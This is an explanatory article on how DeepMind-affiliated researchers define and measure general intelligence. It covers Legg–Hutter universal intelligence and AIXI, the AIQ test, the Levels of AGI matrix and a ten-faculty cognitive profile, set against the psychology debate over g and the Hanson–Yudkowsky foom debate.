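# How DeepMind researchers define generality: Legg–Hutter universal intelligence and Levels of AGI

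## Is intelligence one ability or many, and why does the answer matter?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a computer system that can do the cognitive tasks people can do, though researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), has co-written three papers that try to make the idea precise. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, as one number, its average success over every environment a computer could simulate. *Levels of AGI*, which Legg and seven Google DeepMind colleagues published in 2023, rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, 2026) proposes a separate score for each of ten cognitive faculties, such as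 memory and reasoning.

Whether a measure gives a single score or a profile of ten is not a reliable guide to whether intelligence is one ability or several. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether to use one score or several, and their debate shows why.

### The dispute in psychology

The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. A test like this gives each child many scores. Legg and Hutter called it a central question whether such scores reflect one ability or many, and they reviewed the main answers before offering their own definition of intelligence.

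Charles Spearman thought that one general ability contributes to all the others. He had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *General intelligence*, an article first written for the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example from his data. Pupils' marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. When Spearman combined all the results into one central score, it correlated with French at 0.88, more strongly than English did. He named the common element *g*, for general intelligence. In current tests, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. That is a large share for one factor, though about half of the variation comes from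 something else.

Louis Thurstone rejected the idea of a single ability and proposed seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. J. P. Guilford later proposed 120 abilities, then 150, which critics thought too many to measure separately. Howard Gardner's version, the best known to the public, treats the components as separate "intelligences": linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, and one each for understanding oneself and other people.

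The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, because Spearman's *g* summarises correlations between abilities, and correlated abilities can still differ. Someone can have a high *g* and also an unusually good musical sense. Psychologists therefore arranged the abilities in a hierarchy. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the version behind most intelligence tests today. The model has *g* at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it, and many narrow, task-specific skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (solving new problems by reasoning), crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge), visual processing and processing speed.

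Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences has fared worse. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) reports that it is still disputed for lack of evidence, while the existence of *g* is now largely uncontested. Some critics call the theory a "neuromyth", a popular but unscientific belief about the brain, although *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023) acknowledges that these critics had published little evidence for the label.

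The hierarchy is the settled way to describe test scores, but after a century of work, researchers still don't agree on what *g* is. They have proposed mental energy, brain size, working memory and the speed of neurons.

### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion about whether intelligence is one ability or many comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that a single score can summarise ability. A stronger claim is that scores on different tasks rise and fall together. The strongest is that one mechanism produces performance on all the tasks.

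A person can accept the weakest claim without committing to much, as the decathlon shows. Judges award points in ten events and add them up. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses three imaginary athletes and only two groups of events.

| Athlete | Running | Throwing | Total | Total if throwing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900 | 650 | 1,550 | 2,200 |
| Ben | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
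| Cal | 600 | 850 | 1,450 | 2,300 |

The athletes in this example can be ranked by their total scores, even though the better runners are the worse throwers. A total can be calculated from any set of scores, so it is not evidence of a single underlying athletic ability. The ranking also depends on how the judges weight the events, and doubling the weight on throwing reverses it. Legg and Hutter recognised this difficulty in human testing, called the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, and warned that they would have to deal with it in their own definition.

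Unlike the athletes' results, scores on different mental tests do rise together. This does not establish a common mechanism, as van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. They contrast thermometers with an economic index. Readings from several poor thermometers agree because one real quantity, temperature, drives them all. An economic index also condenses many figures into one, but it does not cause the companies in it to prosper. The mathematics that extracts *g* from test scores works equally well in both situations.

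At least two known arrangements produce a general factor without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed one in answer to Spearman. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* outlines his model, in which the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, people vary independently and equally on each, and every test adds up 50 chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each one measures, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. If each test drew on 67 elements, the correlation would be about 0.67, the figure for French and English. A statistician would find a strong *g* in this population, even though no element would correspond to it.

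The other arrangement is mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues adapted from models of ecosystems. Each ability grows towards a ceiling *K* set by genes and environment, and growth in one ability helps the others grow, as vocabulary and reasoning do for each other. With two abilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, each helping the other with strength *c*, growth stops when *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *c*·*x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *c*·*x*₁. Solving the pair gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *c*·*K*₂)/(1 − *c*²), so a person's adult vocabulary depends partly on their ceiling for reasoning. If the two ceilings are unrelated across people and vary by the same amount, the adult abilities still correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), which is about 0.38 when *c* is 0.2. With many abilities that all help one another equally, the correlations have exactly the pattern a single general factor would produce, so researchers could not distinguish the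 two explanations from adult test scores alone.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticized the sampling model, arguing that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, when a narrow test should draw on few elements, and that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments. Gilles Gignac criticized the mutualism model, arguing that *g* is already stable from about age three, before the abilities have had much time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal defending their own model. But the logical point holds as long as the models are possible, even if they are wrong about people.

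A lack of correlation also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Decathletes use their lungs in all ten events, but if everyone's lungs were equally good, they would contribute nothing to the correlations between events, because correlations reflect only differences between people. Spearman's method therefore could not detect a mechanism that all humans share to the same degree.

### Modules and the speed of AI progress

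How fast AI might pass human ability depends far more on whether its skills share a mechanism than on its score. If a thousand skills all run on one component, an engineer who improves that component improves them all at once. If each skill runs on its own module, a part specialised for one kind of task, the same advance takes a thousand separate improvements, probably by many different teams, and no one team is likely to get far ahead of the rest.

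The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in blog posts in late 2008 and on stage at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Their exchange is known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's powers. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky says that Hanson's view depends on the causes of intelligence being split "very finely into lots of little pieces" that different groups develop in different places. Yudkowsky thinks cognitive science instead shows "a bunch of major systems doing particular tasks" and cooperating, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred little ones. His argument requires only that the parts be few and widely shared, not that a single mechanism do everything.

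Hanson argued the other side in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written just after the event. He thinks the issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights about particular topics. He expects few big ones. He argues that research on innovation finds most value comes from many small improvements, and that intelligence has an extremely wide scope, "basically all mental tasks". He also cites Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and went on to build CYC, a system that contained a great deal of it. Hanson admits that CYC still did not learn fast.

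Yudkowsky and Hanson both treated *g* as a side issue. Yudkowsky called it "pretty weak evidence". Hanson replied that abilities might correlate because people choose partners of similar ability, because skill at one task helps with another, or because brains differ in some overall chemical resource. Improving such a shared resource would presumably lift every skill, but Hanson argued that it would not be a new design and so would give no AI team a secret to discover.

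Yudkowsky relies more on a comparison with chimpanzees. They share about 95 percent of human DNA and have nearly the same brain areas, though some are smaller. The two lines separated only about five million years ago, which he thinks is too little time for much new machinery to evolve. Yet humans do better in every branch of science. If a small change made humans better at shipbuilding, metalwork and mathematics all at once, those skills presumably depend on something in common. An analogy in *general intelligence* makes the same argument: someone who wants to build the first aeroplane would learn more from how birds stay up at all than from why one pigeon outflies another. Hanson attributes the human advantage to culture. Language, free hands and wide ranges let humans pass on discoveries, and culture gives only small benefits until there is enough of it, after which the gains accelerate.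 Both explanations fit the evidence, but that evidence comes from a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged on stage.

Six years later Yudkowsky offered a second example, the DeepMind program AlphaGo Zero. It learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than every earlier version. It also had a simpler design, with one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence that architecture matters more than accumulated knowledge, since the program improved without using centuries of human Go expertise. It is good evidence on that narrower question, but a program that plays only Go cannot show whether an improvement in one skill carries over to others. Yudkowsky himself wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

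The link between a shared mechanism and the speed of AI progress is also looser than the debate suggests. *general intelligence* points out that an AI could overtake people just by running on much faster hardware. An AI that was very good at programming could also easily write itself new specialised modules, and its abilities might then improve quickly even without a deep algorithm connecting them. A single shared mechanism, meanwhile, could prove very hard to improve. But sharing makes each improvement more useful, because the gain spreads to other abilities.

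The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is anything general to improve. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* she says that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist and that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Yudkowsky's side has since conceded part of this. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the companion site to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers yes, but with "substantial overlap". It adds that the practical danger doesn't depend on an exact ranking, and gives the example of two sisters, one better at a single thing and the other better at two thousand, whom few people would call equally intelligent.

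### The term and the people

Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. Legg later came up with the phrase independently, in 2001 according to Burnell and colleagues, or around 2002 as Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and the editors chose "artificial general intelligence", suggested by Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel. Goertzel considers the echo of psychology's *g* one of the term's strengths, but he finds "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

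*Universal Intelligence* appeared in December 2007, before DeepMind existed. Legg was at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and Marcus Hutter was at the Australian National University in Canberra. Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and Hutter later went to work there. "Levels of AGI" and the ten-faculty profile both came out of the company.

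## How did Legg and Hutter reduce intelligence to one number?

Legg and Hutter started with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and picked ten that seemed to share a perspective. W. F. Dearborn, for example, defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience. David Wechsler included dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg described a skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. All ten definitions involve someone dealing with a world outside themselves. The psychologists also wrote about succeeding, which implies a goal, and about learning or adapting, which implies that the world can be unpredictable. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

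The ten agree partly because of how Legg and Hutter chose them. Anne Anastasi, whom they discuss separately, called intelligence a composite of several functions, not a single ability. A statement signed by 52 experts listed particular abilities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter saw no conflict with either. They saw intelligence as the effect of such capacities, which a definition does not have to list.

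### Building the formula

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is the world or task it faces. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, and the way the coins land is the observation. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but a good player who sees too many heads will suspect the coins are biased and change their guess. Rewards take the place of instructions because a simple program, like a dog, could not understand being told what to do.

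To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter had to add up its rewards over time, which meant deciding how much weight to give later rewards. An agent that earns 0.9 in every round has 90 points after 100 rounds. Another might explore for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2, then discover how to earn 1.0 a round, and have only 36 points after 100. By round 1,000, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate makes the agent short-sighted. At 5 percent a round, it will hardly plan more than 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. The value *V*(π, μ) of an agent π in an environment μ is then the total reward it can expect there, a number between 0 and 1.

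Legg and Hutter defined the "wide range" as every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can include chance, since a computer can easily calculate the probabilities of a fair coin toss without being able to predict the result. They also pointed out that no law in standard physics breaks this limit.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so nobody can average over them with equal weights. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests are already marked this way. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, an examiner accepts 10 and would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 58 for *k* = 1 to 5.

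Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The program has to run on some particular computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity *K*(μ) has weight 2^(−*K*(μ)). That is also the chance of producing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over all environments:

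Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

A complex environment can be very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they wanted to reward agents for guessing well about how their world works, even if a good guess sometimes ends badly. In one example, a man offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the 13th note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dull player who says no survives by luck, which should count for little over many environments.

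Suppose, for example, that only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns a reward of 0.4 in each scores 0.4 × (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098), or about 0.063. A specialist that earns a perfect 1.0 in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. Reward in the 3-bit environment counts 128 times as much as reward in the 10-bit one, so a perfect reward in the complex environment cannot make up for failing in the simple one. Complex environments still matter as a group because there can be many more of them. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and only eight of three.

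### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that moves at random comes last, apart from any that try to fail. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. Like the specialist in the example, it can do only one thing, and chess has little weight in the formula. A simple learner scores higher than either. It records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 percent of the time and experiments otherwise. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

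This learner fails at a game that rewards the player only for making a different move from the last one, because its table doesn't record its own last move. A version that remembers two rounds succeeds. Both do badly in a game modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down in the next round. A climb and a slide together give more than five times the reward of two rests, but only an agent that adds up its next two rewards will climb on purpose. Each improved learner can exploit everything the previous one could and more, so its Υ is higher. Legg and Hutter admit that with more complicated agents, it is usually hard to prove which has the higher Υ.

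The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving each the weight 2^(−*K*). It revises these weights after each observation, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the possible environments and the futures they allow. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general. AIXI's top score doesn't independently support the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from Hutter's earlier equations for AIXI.

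### The choice of reference machine

All these scores assume one reference machine. On another, the three environments in the example might need programs of 8, 10 and 2 bits.

| | Bits on machine A | Weight on A | Bits on machine B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.004 |
| Environment 2 | 5 | 0.031 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Environment 3 | 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.25 |
| **Generalist's Υ** | | 0.063 | | 0.10 |
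| **Specialist's Υ** | | 0.001 | | 0.25 |

Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now wins by 0.25 to about 0.10.

Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity can often ignore the choice of machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine alters *K* by no more than the length of that program. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 8 bits hardly matters. In Υ, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 8 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 256, as happened with the third environment.

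Legg and Hutter acknowledged that using a different machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, but said that nobody had found an elegant solution.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can take AIXI from the top of the scale almost to zero. They constructed an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent makes AIXI's first move, and maximum reward forever if it makes any other. If the new reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI, which still uses its old machine, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

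AIXI can also be built on a bad machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" one, which puts most of the weight on a world that seems normal while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. While it does, it gets no evidence that the punishment is imaginary. Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. Conversely, any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

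The choice of machine matters much less for programs that only make predictions. When they predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, for which no such guarantee can exist. Unlike an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it took, a predictor learns the right answer after every guess.

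Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Admitting only machines with a short translation program to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that AIXI may never converge on the best actions if its starting weights are bad. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores enough to overcome any starting weights, though it will take steps that by its own estimate are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. This doesn't fix the measure, because Υ is still a single number only after someone has chosen a machine.

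### Why favour simple environments?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to favouring simple environments, whichever machine is used to measure simplicity. They welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They point out that nature has both, with particles forming galaxies and organic molecules forming mammals. They also find "simplicity" vague. They accept that machine learning researchers have good practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, but those reasons do not depend on the truth being simple.

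The complaint about vagueness does not apply to Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed. The complaint about likelihood is stronger, although some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. For infinitely many weights to have a finite total, only finitely many can exceed any given size, so nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. But the total can be finite whether the weights fall quickly or slowly. Cutting them to a quarter with each extra bit, instead of a half, would also give a finite total and would favour simple environments even more. Legg and Hutter therefore need a further reason for their particular weights, and they appeal to Occam's razor.

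Legg and Hutter's measure can rank agents only because it gives problems unequal weights. According to David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. Suppose that one of two buttons gives a reward in each round. An agent that learns to press the button that gave the last reward does well in games where that button tends to give the next one too, but for every such game there is another in which the reward tends to switch buttons. If all these games count equally, the agent does no better on average than one that presses at random.

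Bruce Edmonds argued from this theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem requires equal weights and that theirs are unequal. The reply is correct, but unequal weights make the ranking depend on the preference that Dominitz and Manski question.

Legg and Hutter left open whether some other theorem might limit the scores of agents that a computer can run. Leike and Hutter later showed that these computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes, at least in a version of Υ that discounts later rewards. A finite table of AIXI's moves for the early rounds would be enough, because later rewards add almost nothing to the score. Nobody could build such a table in practice, so the result doesn't bring any real machine close to AIXI's score.

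### A practical test

Since *K* is uncomputable, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter consider this a problem for testing intelligence, not for defining it, and they compare it to the problem of testing for randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern, but nobody can check for every pattern. Statisticians check for many, but they don't define "random" as passing those checks, because someone could then build a regular sequence that passed.

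*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Legg and Veness avoided calculating *K* by generating environments from random bits. A program of *n* bits is generated with probability 2^(−*n*), so simple environments appear more often and a plain average of the agent's rewards already has roughly the right weights. This saves a lot of computation. The C-Test, an earlier test that did calculate complexity, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

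Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Rewards ran from −100 to +100. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Some programs never stop, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but when programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments they produced seemed incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

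Legg and Veness compared six agents, testing all but the slowest on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest. Freq, which favours the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations, came next. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, scored higher than Freq. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI within the limits of a real computer, scored highest, but it lost this lead in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of the usual 5 gave similar results. Legg and Veness found this somewhat reassuring about the choice of reference machine, but conceded that they had tried only one.

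Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated the experiments in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016). His scores for the simpler agents were within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI's best score after 100,000 rounds was 4.3 points lower, possibly because its original settings were unknown. MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its settings. It averaged 47.5 over 840 configurations, but the averages for different groups of configurations ranged from about 27 to 52.

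Vadinský also found, contrary to the original report, that the number of symbols affected the results. With more symbols, every agent except Freq scored lower, and the order of the agents changed. This looks like a mild case of the reference-machine problem, produced by adjusting BF without changing the language. Alternatively, the agents' settings might have suited the five-symbol version too well. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged that the test "seems to be reliable" but depends on the reference machine and its settings.

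In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) applied the test to two newer agents that learn with neural networks, VPG and PPO, and compared them with Q-learning. The agents differed widely after short training, but with enough training their best scores were similar. Because Q-learning dates from 1989, this similarity may support Vadinský's 2018 suspicion that the test's environments are not yet complex enough to separate agents well.

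## How does "Levels of AGI" measure generality separately from performance?

Universal intelligence adds up an agent's success over all environments, so an agent with a low Υ could be mediocre at everything or superb at one thing and useless elsewhere. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by rating a system on two axes. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. Both axes refer to tasks people recognise, so using them doesn't require calculating an environment's complexity or choosing a reference machine.

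### The matrix

The performance axis has six levels, and the generality axis has two columns, narrow and general. At Level 1, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with an unskilled person. From Level 2 upwards, it compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

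| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
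| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL·E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. "Levels of AGI" places it at Level 5, but in the narrow column, because it does nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 covered more tasks but performed them less well. They could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were weaker at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things, so the paper classed them as "Emerging AGI". That label is easy to misread, because Morris and colleagues thought that the next level, "Competent AGI", was the one that matched most earlier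 definitions of AGI. No public system had reached it when they wrote.

"Levels of AGI" describes its ratings of AI systems as approximate. For instance, it rates DALL·E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although by the paper's own rule it should be compared with people who can draw.

### Six principles and one condition

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should require both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, which involve monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Physical tasks count in a system's favor but aren't required. A system should get credit for what it could do even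 if nobody has deployed it. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life. A definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI, not only an endpoint.

A system in the general column must also be able to learn new skills, so a program that had only memorised how to do 10,000 different tasks would not qualify, despite its breadth. Morris and colleagues call this ability essential because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use in advance. It involves related abilities, such as choosing a suitable way to learn. They would also test whether a system asks for help when it needs to, which depends on judging the limits of its own ability, and whether it can work out what people think.

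"Levels of AGI" is less clear about how strictly to apply the condition. It describes metacognitive abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality, but later leaves open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to earn a given level. It also puts the chatbots of 2023 in the general column. These chatbots could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, but they did not keep the skill after the conversation ended.

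### Ten scores, several verdicts

Generality counts the tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, so measuring it requires choosing a level of performance first. Suppose a system's percentiles relative to skilled adults on ten tasks are 99, 99, 95, 92, 70, 65, 60, 55, 30 and 10. It reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks, the 90th on four and the 99th on two, so its breadth is 80, 40 or 20 percent, depending on the threshold. Raising the 30 to 50 would make the system more general at the 50th-percentile threshold, even though it attempts no new tasks. Raising the 70, 65, 60 and 55 to 89 would leave its breadth unchanged at all three thresholds, though the system would be much better at those four tasks.

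To earn a level, a general system must reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. With ten tasks, the definition of "most" determines which score decides the rating. If it means at least six, for example, the sixth-highest score does. The table assumes that the system can learn new skills and does at least as well as an unskilled person on every task.

| Tasks that must reach the threshold | Deciding score | Rating |
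|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 65 | Competent AGI |
| 8 of 10 | 55 | Competent AGI |
| 9 of 10 | 30 | Emerging AGI |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues don't set an exact share of tasks. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A 90 percent rule, which they mention as an illustration, would make this system Emerging, while the ordinary meaning of "most" would make it Competent. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, by contrast, would take success on at least eight of ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality, in a test that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes.

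The list of tasks matters as much as the share. If the benchmark's designers split each of the system's two weak tasks into three, it would reach the 50th percentile on eight tasks out of 14, or 57 percent, with no change in its abilities. Choosing which tasks to list is therefore another form of the weighting problem in Υ. Morris and colleagues don't propose a list, but they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Until somebody builds one, the ratings in the matrix are informed estimates.

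### Five degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, but their matrix gives it only two values. They would class a fully self-driving car as narrow, like AlphaGo, although driving involves many more kinds of task than playing Go. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. They argue that a specialised system may be dangerous in its own field, but a general one can spread risks from one sector to another.

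Their scale starts at G.0, for a system that can do nothing, and has five levels above it:

| Level | Range of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognition | – |
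| G.5 | All of them | – |

This scale describes breadth better than two columns do, but breadth still depends on performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of an agent that can "master" a task or "operate successfully" in a domain, but they give no percentile for either phrase. If the ten scores in the example stood for ten domains, the system would be at G.4 if success meant the 50th percentile and at G.3 if it meant the 90th. The word "most" also appears again in the definition of G.4.

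### Ten faculties instead of a list of tasks

The 2026 framework from DeepMind is an attempt to say what a test of generality should cover. Burnell and colleagues took their categories from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception, which takes in information
- generation, which produces speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
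- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten won't be able to do some real-world tasks that most people can.

The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each cognitive faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which gives its cognitive profile.

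"Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 such adults can program, and that a system writes better code than 20 of the 50 and all of the other 950. It beats 40 percent of the programmers, which is too few for Level 2, but 97 percent of the whole sample. For skills that nearly everyone has, the two comparisons give almost the same result. The difference will matter most in the part of the memory faculty that covers specialist knowledge, such as coding, law and medicine.

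Burnell and colleagues don't set a score at which a system becomes an AGI, but they describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before concluding anything. If the ten scores in the example were faculty scores, the 30 and the 10 would give the system the first profile, despite its two 99s.

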